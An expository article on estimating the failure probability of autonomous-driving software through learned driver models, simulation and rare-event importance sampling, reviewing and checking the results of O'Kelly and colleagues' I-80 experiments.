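# Estimating the failure risk of safety-critical machine learning with data-driven generative models and simulation

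## How the failure probability is defined and why it is hard to measure

Safety-critical systems, such as driving software, insulin controllers and runway-detection systems for aircraft, can injure or kill people when they fail. Many now contain machine-learned parts whose behaviour nobody can determine by reading the code. Before putting such a system into service, engineers want to know how often it will fail. One way to estimate this is to fit a statistical model to recorded data about the conditions the system meets, draw new situations from that model, run the system through them in a simulator, and calculate the failure rate.

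*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha, Namkoong, Duchi and Tedrake, 2018) set out this approach for driving software and called it the "risk-based framework". Statisticians already had methods for estimating very small probabilities, and other researchers had tried one of them on two-dimensional models of car-following and lane changes. The 2018 paper combined such a method with a model of human drivers learned from traffic recordings and a simulator realistic enough to feed camera images to a complete driving system.

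### Scenarios, scores and thresholds

Suppose a driving system fails about once in 100,000 scenarios. This figure is realistic, since O'Kelly and colleagues found a rate close to it for one of their test drivers on a simulated highway. To measure such a rate, we first need to define exactly what "scenario", "fails" and "once in 100,000" mean.

A scenario, written X, is one full setting of a simulation: where every vehicle starts and how fast it moves, what the surroundings look like, and how the other drivers behave. Some scenarios are common and others almost never happen, and the base distribution, P0, records this. It is a probability distribution over scenarios that stands for ordinary operation. A generative model, meaning a model fitted to recorded data from which new scenarios can be drawn, usually supplies it. The safety score, f, is a number computed from one simulated run, low when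 the run was dangerous. The tester picks a threshold γ and counts a run as a failure when its score is γ or less. The failure probability is then

pγ = P0(f(X) ≤ γ),

the probability that a scenario drawn from ordinary operation gives a score at or below the threshold. For the system in the example, pγ is 10⁻⁵.

Estimating pγ requires a generative model, a simulator and an estimator. The generative model supplies P0, the simulator runs a scenario with the system under test and returns f(X), and the estimator chooses which scenarios to run and uses their scores to estimate pγ. More runs reduce the estimator's error, and the tester can usually gauge the remaining error from the runs themselves. But more runs can't correct a generative model whose drivers never look at their phones, or a simulator whose tyres grip too well. Fidelity, which is how closely the model or simulator matches the real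 world in the respects that affect failure, has to be achieved by other means.

The estimator treats the system under test as a black box. It needs one number per run, f(X), and no access to the system's code or neural networks. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, count this as a practical advantage, since a manufacturer can submit its software to an outside tester without revealing how it works. They also acknowledge that a single score biases the assessment towards whatever it measures. Their list of possible scores includes the hardest acceleration or jerk in a run (with the sign reversed, so that low still means dangerous), the smallest distance to any other object, and the errors of the perception system alone.

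For driving, the score in the 2018 paper is the smallest time-to-collision in the run. Time-to-collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. It equals −r/ṙ, where r is the distance between them and ṙ is the rate at which that distance changes. If a car is 30 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the time-to-collision is three seconds. At every time step, O'Kelly and colleagues' software casts rays in all directions from the centre of the tested car, finds the distance at which each ray meets another vehicle, and divides that distance by the closing speed. The smallest value over all rays and all time steps is f(X).

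Because the score is measured from the tested car's centre, it never reaches zero, even in a crash. The simulator counts contact between two car bodies as a crash and ends the run there, while the other vehicle is still some way from that centre. Among the published sample runs, one crash and one run without a crash share a minimum time-to-collision of 0.23 seconds, and another crash has a minimum of 0.56 seconds, so no threshold separates the crashes from the near misses. Although the paper refers to the probability of an accident, pγ is therefore strictly the probability of a very low time-to-collision, which is closely related.

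### The cost of counting failures

The simplest way to estimate pγ, called naive Monte Carlo, is to draw N scenarios from P0, run them all and report the share that fail. The estimate is correct on average, but when failures are rare, getting a precise one takes an extremely large number of runs.

The cost follows from a few lines of arithmetic. Write p for pγ. Each run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a small p the useful measure is the error relative to p itself: an error of 0.001 hardly matters when p is one half and makes the estimate worthless when p is 10⁻⁵. Dividing the standard error by p gives √((1 − p)/(Np)). Setting this equal to a desired relative error ε and solving for N gives

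N = (1 − p)/(p ε²) ≈ 1/(p ε²).

With p = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 10%, N is 100,000 × 100, or ten million runs. The precision depends on the number of failures observed. Getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 failures, and a failure occurs once every 100,000 runs on average. At ten seconds a run, a single processor would need a little over three years.

With a smaller budget, the tester may see no failures from which to estimate the probability. If the system fails on average once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 100,000 runs is about 37%. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proves a more general but looser bound: for a failure probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in 1/p samples is at least e⁻², or about 14%. A tester who sees no failures in that many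 runs cannot reliably tell the faulty system from one that never crashes.

The test also needs more runs as the system improves: software that is ten times safer needs ten times as many. If the probability of a low score falls exponentially towards the dangerous end, as it does for many distributions, lowering the threshold in equal steps makes the number of runs grow exponentially. Driving software also changes often, sometimes daily, so the test may have to be repeated many times.

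### Drawing dangerous scenarios on purpose

Rare-event simulation is the family of methods for estimating very small probabilities with fewer runs than this. Many of them rest on importance sampling. The tester draws scenarios from some other distribution, Q, in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. The correction is exact, because multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing:

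pγ = Σ P0(x) · 1{f(x) ≤ γ} = Σ Q(x) · [P0(x)/Q(x)] · 1{f(x) ≤ γ}.

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all scenarios. For continuous scenarios, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. The right-hand side is an average under Q, so the tester can estimate it by drawing scenarios from Q. Each failing run gets the weight P0(x)/Q(x), called the likelihood ratio, every other run gets zero, and the mean over all runs is the estimate. This requires only that Q can produce every failing scenario that P0 can produce.

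A world with only four scenarios shows the reweighting at work.

| Scenario | Outcome | P0 | Q | Weight P0/Q | Ideal Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | passes | 0.9000 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Heavy traffic | passes | 0.0990 | 0.25 | 0.396 | 0 |
| Sudden cut-in | fails | 0.0008 | 0.25 | 0.0032 | 0.8 |
| Stalled car in lane | fails | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.2 |

The true failure probability is 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001. A hundred naive Monte Carlo runs would most likely contain no failure. A hundred runs from Q contain about 25 cut-ins and 25 stalled cars, and the weighted mean is (25 × 0.0032 + 25 × 0.0008)/100 = 0.001. In practice the split will vary. With 28 cut-ins and 22 stalled cars, for example, the estimate is 0.00107, which is 7% too high. The typical error for 100 runs from Q is about 13%, and naive Monte Carlo would need about 58,000 runs to match it.

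A bad choice of Q, however, can produce a misleading estimate. Suppose Q produces the stalled car half the time and the cut-in once in 100,000 draws. The identity still holds, but a hundred runs will almost certainly contain no cut-in. The tester will then report a failure probability near 0.0002, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of about 10%, and nothing in the data will show that the cut-in is missing.

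The last column of the table gives the best possible Q. It puts no probability on safe scenarios and keeps the failing ones in their natural proportions, so each has probability P0(x)/pγ. Every weight then equals pγ, so a single run would give the exact failure probability. O'Kelly and colleagues write this distribution down but note that nobody can use it, because its formula contains pγ, the quantity being estimated. Drawing from P0 and keeping only the failures does produce samples from the ideal distribution, but it takes as many simulations as naive Monte Carlo. Practical methods approach the ideal distribution gradually, starting with a lenient threshold that many runs fall below and tightening it in stages.

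The search also produces a collection of dangerous scenarios, each with its likelihood under P0. Engineers value this collection in itself because it lets them fix common failures before rare ones.

### What road testing would take

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far real autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are safe. Their calculation, published in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, was the historical motive for this research. Their benchmark was the 2013 record of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The calculation has three versions, which differ in how much the test has to show.

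| Miles needed to show… | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no worse than the human one, if no failure occurs (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate itself to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

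The 8.8 billion comes from the naive Monte Carlo formula, with miles in place of runs. Estimating the death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. It would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles, 400 years for the 8.8 billion and about 500 for the 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the 11 billion would rise to 215 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation.

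Ten years after the RAND study, Waymo reported in a post of 24 September 2026 that it had driven over 270 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June. That is more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, just short of the smallest figure for deaths, and about a thirtieth of the 8.8 billion. Waymo claims large reductions in injury crashes and makes no separate claim about deaths, which is roughly what this mileage can support. The mileage does not overturn the RAND argument, because Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show *before* release, and Waymo gathered these miles over years of operation. Other operators are harder to judge because, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), they publish little or no mileage, and no national rule in the United States requires them to.

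If a system fails once in 100,000 scenarios and each scenario covers two kilometres of road, it fails about once in 124,000 miles. American drivers have one reported crash in about 526,000 miles. If every failure were a crash, even this small probability per scenario would mean about four times the human crash rate.

### Why a probability, and not a proof or a single crash

Simulation alone does not determine what to compute. O'Kelly and colleagues could have chosen either of two established alternatives to estimating a failure probability: formal verification, which seeks a mathematical proof that a system can never violate a stated specification, or falsification, which searches for any scenario in which the system fails.

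Their main objection to verification is that nobody can write the specification. For example, it is unclear whether a car behaves correctly if it runs a red light, harming no one, to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Any rule about such cases needs exceptions, and the exceptions need exceptions. They also argue that the specification cannot simply forbid crashes, because other drivers can always cause one. It has to assign blame, which they consider subjective and impossible to characterise completely. Exhaustive verification is also largely undecidable for systems that, like a car, mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Norden and colleagues add that verifying most modern neural networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the networks grow. Estimating the probability of the dangerous event avoids the question of blame.

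Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had answered much of this a year earlier. They agree that no car can be safe against everything, because a car boxed in on all sides has no action that rules out a collision. They instead require that the car never *cause* a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules that would prevent all crashes if everyone on the road followed them.

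They also make a good argument against simulation. Suppose a simulator predicts the crash rate of one driving policy almost perfectly, but a new policy has a 10⁻⁸ probability of doing something strange that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The earlier validation doesn't show how simulated people would react, because the old policy never did this. They conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy.

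The effect of this blind spot depends on the failure rate being estimated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving, and a blind spot of 10⁻⁸ would be ten times that rate. For a system that fails once in 100,000 scenarios, the same blind spot would change the estimate by only 0.1%. But the unmodelled reactions may not be that rare, and O'Kelly and colleagues concede that recordings of ordinary traffic contain no information about how people behave around autonomous cars.

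Formal verification also had gaps. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, knew of no automatic tool that could prove or even express the Mobileye properties, and their own formal version covered only a finite number of cars on a straight road. The rules also contain parameters that developers and regulators have to agree on. Proving that a car is never at fault doesn't establish how often it will crash, since a car that brakes hard and often may be hit from behind many times without being at fault. O'Kelly and colleagues call formal verification and probability estimation complementary, which seems right because a proof still holds when traffic changes, while a probability covers the crashes that a proof about blame leaves out.

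Norden and colleagues object that falsification, the search for any crash, will find one but not show how likely it is. They report that such searches often return exotic scenarios that give engineers no guidance on what to fix first. They describe falsification as finding the lowest-scoring scenario, whereas a risk estimate must cover all scenarios that score below the acceptable level.

Defenders of falsification can argue that a failing case is useful even without P0. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), for example, checks runs against properties written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, and targets high-risk situations rather than simulated distance. The tests exposed faults in the driving policies and also in the simulator, where a car could stop from 10 metres per second in under 3.5 metres,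 a deceleration of more than 14 metres per second squared that the paper calls impossible in reality. If the system under test could brake like that, a failure probability estimated with the same simulator would be too low, and its error bars would not reflect this error.

Searching for failures and estimating their probability also overlap. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) estimate the distribution over failures so that they can draw many different failures rather than just one. They split a scene into pairs of the tested car and one other vehicle, solve each pair separately and recombine the solutions. They found more failures than the baseline methods in scenes with two and five vehicles. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their search still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently when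 P0 is wrong. That is true, but the method is then falsification with an unreliable ranking. Computing a probability is only justified if P0 is roughly right.

Sinha later extended the approach beyond cars in his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Safety-critical machine learning* (2020), which covers both the training and the testing of such systems. The part on testing views them "through the lens of risk" and again contrasts estimating the probability of failure with formal verification. It adds a new rare-event method and uses the resulting estimates in several applications to compare models and quickly identify which conditions their failure rates are sensitive to.

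## Highway driving on Interstate 80: learning driver behaviour and searching for crashes

O'Kelly and colleagues tried their framework on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, about two kilometres long. One of the six cars is the system under test, and the other five follow a model of human drivers that the researchers fitted to recordings from the same road.

The researchers tested two driving programs. The lidar policy is a neural network that learned to drive by imitation and relies mainly on lidar, which measures the distance to surrounding objects with laser beams. The vision policy is a highway autopilot network that turns a camera image, rendered by the simulator, and lidar readings directly into control commands. Both are research programs, so we can learn about the method from their failure rates, but very little about any car on sale. They ran each program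 whole, from sensor input to control command, because faults in complex systems often arise where two components meet.

### Forty-five minutes of traffic

The driver model is learned from NGSim (Next Generation Simulation), a public collection of traffic recordings. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) describes the part recorded in Emeryville. On 13 April 2005, seven synchronised cameras on top of a 30-storey building filmed about 500 metres of the eastbound freeway, a stretch with six lanes and an on-ramp. Software then extracted every vehicle's position from the video at intervals of a tenth of a second. The recordings cover 4:00 to 4:15 p.m. and 5:00 to 5:30 p.m., as congestion built up and then peaked.

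This is very little driving for studying crashes. A freeway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so six lanes could have carried about 9,000 cars in 45 minutes. If each drove 500 metres, together they would have covered about 2,800 miles. At the average American crash rate, the chance that the recordings contain even one reported crash is around 1 in 190. The model's behaviour in the seconds before a collision is therefore extrapolated from drivers who did not collide.

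### Turning recordings into drivers

A driver model, or policy, takes in what a driver can perceive and returns a probability distribution over the driver's next action. The simplest way to get one is behavioural cloning, which trains a network on recorded driving to predict the driver's action from the situation at each moment. This works for a second or two, but then a small error moves the simulated car towards the edge of the road, where the recordings contain few examples, so the next prediction is worse and the car drifts further. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, call these cascading errors and note that on highways they lead to off-road driving and collisions.

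O'Kelly and colleagues instead used generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL trains two networks against each other. The generator is the policy itself. The discriminator receives a situation s and an action u and outputs D(s, u), its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the recordings. Training alternates between three steps:

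1. The generator drives in simulation and produces a batch of situation-action pairs.
2. The discriminator learns to tell these pairs from recorded ones.
3. The generator's weights change so as to increase its total reward over the drive, where each moment earns −log(1 − D(s, u)).

The reward is about 0.1 for a pair that the discriminator rates as 10% likely to be real, 0.7 for one rated at 50% and 2.3 for one rated at 90%. It is defined for every situation, including those that no recorded driver entered, and it adds up over time. Drifting towards the edge of the road reduces later rewards, so the policy learns to steer back, whereas a behavioural clone is not trained on the consequences of its own mistakes.

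Ho and Ermon express the aim of this procedure mathematically using a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often a driver following the policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there. With no restriction on the reward function, imitation would reproduce the human occupancy measure exactly. They point out that exact matching is useless with a finite set of recordings, because it would rule out every situation-action pair missing from them. GAIL instead penalises the mismatch smoothly, and the discriminator network interpolates between recorded pairs.

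The crashes occur in those gaps. O'Kelly and colleagues wanted simulated drivers that behave like people "even in scenarios distinct from those in the data". A later review, *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023), is more pessimistic. It concludes that GAIL cannot learn for situations beyond the training ones, because it yields only a policy, without the reward function that explains it. A policy will still output some action in an unfamiliar situation, but the recordings cannot be used to check whether a person would have done the same.

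The third training step is the hard one because ordinary GAIL treats the simulator as a black box. The learning algorithm has to estimate by trial how a change in the policy alters the drive, and these estimates are noisy. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, add a third network, the forward model, which predicts the next situation from the current one and the action. The whole drive then becomes one differentiable function of the policy's weights, so the algorithm can calculate the gradient by the chain rule. With four demonstrations of a simulated one-legged hopping robot, behavioural cloning scored 51 points, ordinary GAIL 3,614 and the model-based version 3,670.

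O'Kelly and colleagues chose this model-based version, which has its own weakness. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) explains that an accurate forward model is often very hard to learn, and that errors in the model can bias the gradient so badly that training may fail to converge.

### How human are the simulated drivers?

O'Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests by Kuefler and colleagues, who also used NGSim, as evidence that GAIL drivers behave like people. At each step, the policies in those tests received 51 numbers, including the car's speed, its position in its lane and readings from 20 lidar-like beams, and returned an acceleration and a turn rate. Kuefler and colleagues simulated each of 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times and compared the results with the recordings.

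The best GAIL policy, a network with memory, came closer than any competitor to the human data on lane changes, collisions and time spent off the road. It also matched speeds, accelerations and times-to-collision well. It did poorly on turn rate and jerk because it kept alternating between small left and right corrections where a person would hold the wheel still. It did not match the human rate of hard braking because it rarely took extreme actions. O'Kelly and colleagues include turn rate, jerk and hard braking among the measures on which these tests validated GAIL, but the results do not support that claim for these three measures.

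Hard braking matters most for a failure rate, and it is difficult to say whether the error makes the estimated rate too high or too low. A car that seldom brakes hard is easier to follow, so the tested car faces fewer emergencies ahead, but the same car is more likely to run into the tested car from behind.

A further problem is that Kuefler and colleagues tested the learned policy in only one car, while the others replayed their recorded paths, apart from an emergency-braking rule. But on the simulated I-80, five learned drivers react to each other and to the tested car. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) found in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* that performance fell quickly as a single GAIL policy controlled more of the cars. A small error by one car exposed its neighbours to behaviour that was absent from their training, and the disturbance spread until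 many cars had left the road or collided.

To fix this, the researchers trained the policy in many cars at once, adding ten cars every 200 rounds until there were 100. The resulting drivers collided, braked hard and left the road less often. The researchers assumed that all drivers want the same things, which they acknowledge is false of real traffic. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya and Wulfe (2020) later added explicit driving knowledge to the training and addressed hidden differences between drivers, which plain GAIL may miss.

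If the five drivers on the simulated I-80 share the instability of drivers trained one at a time, some of the dangerous runs come from pile-ups that human traffic would not produce, and the estimated failure probability is too high. The effect may be small, since five cars are far fewer than 100. A peer reviewer of the paper by O'Kelly and colleagues asked for a direct check of how accurately the model predicts drivers it was not trained on.

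### From one driver to a distribution over drivers

Training GAIL once gives one policy, but the framework needs a distribution over policies so that the simulator can draw a new one for every run. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of generators separately on the same task, which gave each generator somewhat different weights, and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to those weights.

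To keep the problem manageable, only the last layer of the network varies from one draw to the next. It connects 100 units to 4 outputs, so it has 400 weights and 4 constants. These 404 numbers form a vector ξ with the normal distribution N(μ₀, Σ₀), where μ₀ is the mean and Σ₀ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how each pair varies together.

A 404 × 404 covariance matrix has 81,810 distinct entries, and the ensemble had fewer members than the 404 numbers in ξ, so the sample covariance is imprecise. It also has no inverse, because the sample covariance of m vectors can describe variation in at most m − 1 directions and gives zero variance in every other. Importance sampling needs densities to compute its likelihood ratios, and the density of a normal distribution contains the inverse of the covariance, so the raw sample covariance cannot be used here.

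The graphical lasso solves this by estimating the inverse directly. If S is the sample covariance and Ω the inverse to be found, it maximises

log det Ω − trace(SΩ) − λ Σ |Ωᵢⱼ|.

The first two terms measure how well Ω fits the ensemble. The last penalizes nonzero entries with strength λ, which drives most entries to exactly zero. A zero in position (i, j) means that weights i and j are independent given all the other weights. The method thus assumes that most pairs of weights have no direct connection, but it always gives an invertible matrix, even from a small ensemble.

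O'Kelly and colleagues describe the spread of this distribution as uncertainty about the network's weights, which is different from variety among drivers. With unlimited recordings and perfect training, all members of the ensemble would behave the same way and the spread would shrink to nothing, but real drivers would still differ from each other as much as before. The model would then have to represent those differences through the randomness in each policy's choice of action.

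A scenario also contains only one ξ, so all five surrounding cars drive with the same policy. If one policy in 100 is reckless, 1% of scenarios contain five reckless drivers and the rest contain none. If ξ were drawn independently for each car, about 5% of scenarios would contain at least one reckless driver and practically none would contain five. Using the same policy for all five cars could raise or lower the failure probability, depending on how much worse five reckless drivers are than one.

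### The part nobody learned from data

Each scenario also needs starting conditions. O'Kelly and colleagues set the distributions for these by hand, and say that they "postulated" the base distribution.

| Quantity | Distribution under P0 | Range | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the road | 40·Beta(2,2) + 80 | 80 to 120 m | 100 m | set by hand |
| Offset from lane centre | 0.5·Beta(2,2) − 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 m | 0 | set by hand |
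| Heading | 7.2·Beta(2,2) − 3.6 | −3.6° to 3.6° | 0° | set by hand |
| Starting speed | 10·Beta(2,2) + 10 | 10 to 20 m/s | 15 m/s | set by hand |
| Driver policy ξ (404 numbers) | N(μ₀, Σ₀) | unlimited | μ₀ | NGSim, through the GAIL ensemble |

The Beta(2,2) density is a symmetric hump on the interval from 0 to 1 that falls to zero at both ends. Its standard deviation is 0.22, so starting speeds typically lie within about 2 metres per second of the mean. With six cars, the first four rows add 24 numbers to the 404 weights.

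With these choices, all six cars start within the same 40 metres of road, none starts faster than 45 miles per hour, and a car's starting speed is independent of the gap in front of it, although people tend to leave more room when they drive faster. The NGSim recordings contain real positions and speeds and could have supplied better distributions. The estimated failure probability therefore depends on assumed starting positions and speeds, even though the other drivers' behaviour is modelled from data.

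### Searching with the cross-entropy method

Once they had P0, the researchers used the cross-entropy method to choose their sampling distribution. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, by De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, presents the method as a general tool for both optimisation and rare-event simulation.

The method starts from a family of distributions Pθ that a few adjustable parameters θ describe. The search looks for the member of the family closest to the ideal sampling distribution, which contains only failing scenarios. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising it amounts to fitting Pθ to the failing scenarios by maximum likelihood. At the beginning there are almost no failing scenarios to fit, so the search works towards them in rounds:

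1. Draw N scenarios from the current Pθ and run them. The first round can simply use P0.
2. Sort the scores and find the ρ-quantile, the score that a fraction ρ of the runs fall at or below. With ρ = 0.01 and 5,000 runs, it is the 50th lowest. This becomes the round's provisional threshold, or the real threshold γ does if the quantile has already dropped below it.
3. Give every run at or below the provisional threshold its likelihood ratio P0(x)/Pθ(x) as a weight, and every other run zero.
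4. Refit θ to the weighted runs, move most of the way from the old value to the new one, and start again.

(In step 2 the paper's pseudocode takes the lower of the two thresholds. Its text requires the higher one, and the lower would leave the first rounds with nothing to fit.)

To illustrate one round, suppose a scenario is a single number x that describes how aggressively the car behind approaches and has a standard normal distribution under P0. The score is f(x) = 4 − x, and the system fails when the score is 0 or less. This requires x to be at least 4, which happens in about one in 31,600 scenarios under P0. The search can change the normal distribution's mean θ but not its standard deviation, which stays at 1.

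Suppose earlier rounds have moved θ from 0 to 1, and ten draws now give

−0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 3.0.

With ρ = 0.2, the two lowest scores count. They are 1.0 (from x = 3.0) and 2.0 (from x = 2.0), so the provisional threshold is 2.0. The likelihood ratio between a normal distribution with mean 0 and one with mean 1 is exp(½ − x), which gives a weight of 0.223 for x = 2.0 and 0.082 for x = 3.0. The weighted mean is

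(0.223 × 2.0 + 0.082 × 3.0) / (0.223 + 0.082) = 2.27.

Without weights the average would be 2.5. The weights lower it because x = 3 is much rarer than x = 2 in ordinary traffic, and the search is meant to find dangers that are likely under P0. The division by the sum of the weights is necessary, though the paper's formula omits it. With the step size of 0.8 that O'Kelly and colleagues used, the new mean is 0.8 × 2.27 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.02. One round has moved the sampling distribution a quarter of the way from ordinary traffic to the edge of the failure region.

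With larger samples, further rounds bring θ close to 4.23, the average of x among failing scenarios. At that value, about 59% of draws fail, and estimating the failure probability to within 10% takes 450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for naive Monte Carlo.

### Keeping the search close to ordinary traffic

Nothing like this 7,000-fold saving appeared on the simulated I-80. The toy problem has one dimension, and the real one has more than 400.

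Likelihood ratios vary widely in many dimensions. If the search moves the mean of each of the 404 weights by a fraction δ of its standard deviation, and we treat the weights as independent for simplicity, the variance of the likelihood ratio relative to its squared mean is exp(404δ²) − 1. This is 1.7 for δ = 0.05 and 56 for δ = 0.1. For δ = 0.2, still a small shift in any single weight, it is about ten million. A few runs would then determine nearly all of the estimate, making it useless even if every run were a failure.

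O'Kelly and colleagues therefore confined the search to a small region around P0. They allowed the mean of each network weight to move by at most 0.01 and kept the covariance fixed. For the starting conditions, they allowed any Beta distribution with both parameters between 1.5 and 7, which changes how likely the values are but not their ranges. They give numerical stability as the main reason for these limits. They also wanted the driving to stay reasonably human, since a policy far from μ₀ may drive in ways no person would.

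However, requiring the sampler to stay near μ₀ makes the search less effective. If the tested car fails mostly against drivers whose weights lie far from μ₀, the sampler will still rarely draw those drivers.

### What the lidar policy's numbers show

For the lidar policy, the search ran for 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each, with a target threshold of 0.14 seconds. O'Kelly and colleagues then drew 100,000 scenarios from the distribution the search had found and compared the resulting estimates with those from naive Monte Carlo. They also made 1.3 million naive runs as a baseline. The estimates below are dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors.

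| Threshold γ (seconds) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, 1.3 million runs | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 8.06 ± 0.79 | 133 ± 3.2 | 186 ± 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 1.98 ± 0.89 | 6.61 ± 1.5 | 108 ± 9.5 | 164 ± 14 |
| Naive, 100,000 runs | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 132 ± 11.5 | 185 ± 13.6 |

The probability depends steeply on the threshold γ. Raising γ from 0.14 to 0.15 seconds multiplies the probability by more than six, and raising γ to 0.20 seconds increases it 150-fold. Since no threshold separates crashes from near misses, a tester could report almost any failure rate in this range by choosing γ.

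For this policy, the search produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo, and the paper reports a range of 2 to 20 over both policies. But ten times as many failures do not make an estimate as precise as ten times as many naive runs would, because the failures carry unequal weights. The paper reports a variance 2 to 16 times lower, depending on the threshold. The standard errors in the table imply a smaller improvement. Compared with 100,000 naive runs, the variance is lower by factors of 2.5, 4.4 and 1.5 at the first three thresholds and slightly higher at the fourth. O'Kelly and colleagues had claimed a speed-up of 1.5 to 5 times in the version they first submitted for review, which fits these figures better.

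The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used in the search. Using all 600,000 runs for naive Monte Carlo would have given standard errors of about 0.46, 1.2, 4.7 and 5.6, smaller than the cross-entropy errors at every threshold. The cross-entropy method might be more efficient than naive Monte Carlo with a shorter search, or if a tester could reuse the sampling distribution for the next version of the software.

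At 0.14 and 0.15 seconds, the cross-entropy estimates lie within one combined standard error of the baseline. At 0.19 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate is 108 and the baseline is 133. The combined standard error is √(9.5² + 3.2²) ≈ 10, so the gap of 25 is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large a little over 1% of the time. At 0.20 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate is 1.5 standard errors below the baseline. With four comparisons from the same runs, a single gap of 2.5 standard errors only suggests that the two methods disagree.

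The search aimed at 0.14 seconds, however, so the resulting distribution may seldom produce some kinds of danger found in runs that score between 0.15 and 0.19. If so, the resulting estimate would usually be too low and look more precise than it is, as in the earlier example of the cut-in that never came up.

The Beta distributions make this worse. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the search roughly halved the variance of the starting conditions. For a symmetric Beta distribution, this means changing from Beta(2,2) to Beta(4.5,4.5), which puts much less probability near the ends of each range. The likelihood ratio grows without limit there, and its variance is infinite once either parameter reaches 4. If dangerous runs occur near those ends, most samples will miss the few scenarios with enormous weights, so both the estimate and its reported error will be too small.

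### The vision policy

Simulating the vision policy took about 15 times as long per run, because the simulator has to render what the camera sees. O'Kelly and colleagues kept ρ = 0.01 from the lidar experiments and cut the search to 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. They then made 50,000 runs with each method. The results are in the same units as before. Their caption names the non-vision policy, evidently by mistake, since the text describes the vision one.

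| Threshold γ (seconds) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 50,000 runs | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |
| Naive, 50,000 runs | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The method looks more efficient here. The search found up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo, and the variance is lower by factors of about 4 to 8 at the first three thresholds. At those thresholds, the method is more efficient than naive Monte Carlo even after counting the 20,000 search runs. The researchers saw similar behaviour with rounds of only 100 runs, which would reduce the computation needed for the search to almost nothing.

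But all four cross-entropy estimates are lower than the naive ones, and at 0.24 seconds the gap is again about 2.5 combined standard errors. Across both policies, seven of the eight estimates are below the comparable naive figure. The thresholds for each policy share the same runs, so this is much weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be. The jump in the estimate between 0.24 and 0.25 seconds is another reason for caution, because the standard error more than quadruples, which means that a few heavily weighted runs account for much of the increase. O'Kelly and colleagues call their estimate better calibrated than the naive one, but the table cannot show that without a long naive run for the vision policy like the one they had for the lidar policy.

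In the naive counts, the vision policy scored 0.25 seconds or less in 67.5 runs per 100,000, and the lidar policy scored 0.20 seconds or less in 186 per 100,000. The vision policy can't have scored 0.20 or less more often than it scored 0.25 or less, so the lidar policy reached the 0.20 threshold at least 2.7 times as often as the vision policy. This ranking depends less on the exact form of P0 than the rates do, because both policies faced the same simulated traffic.

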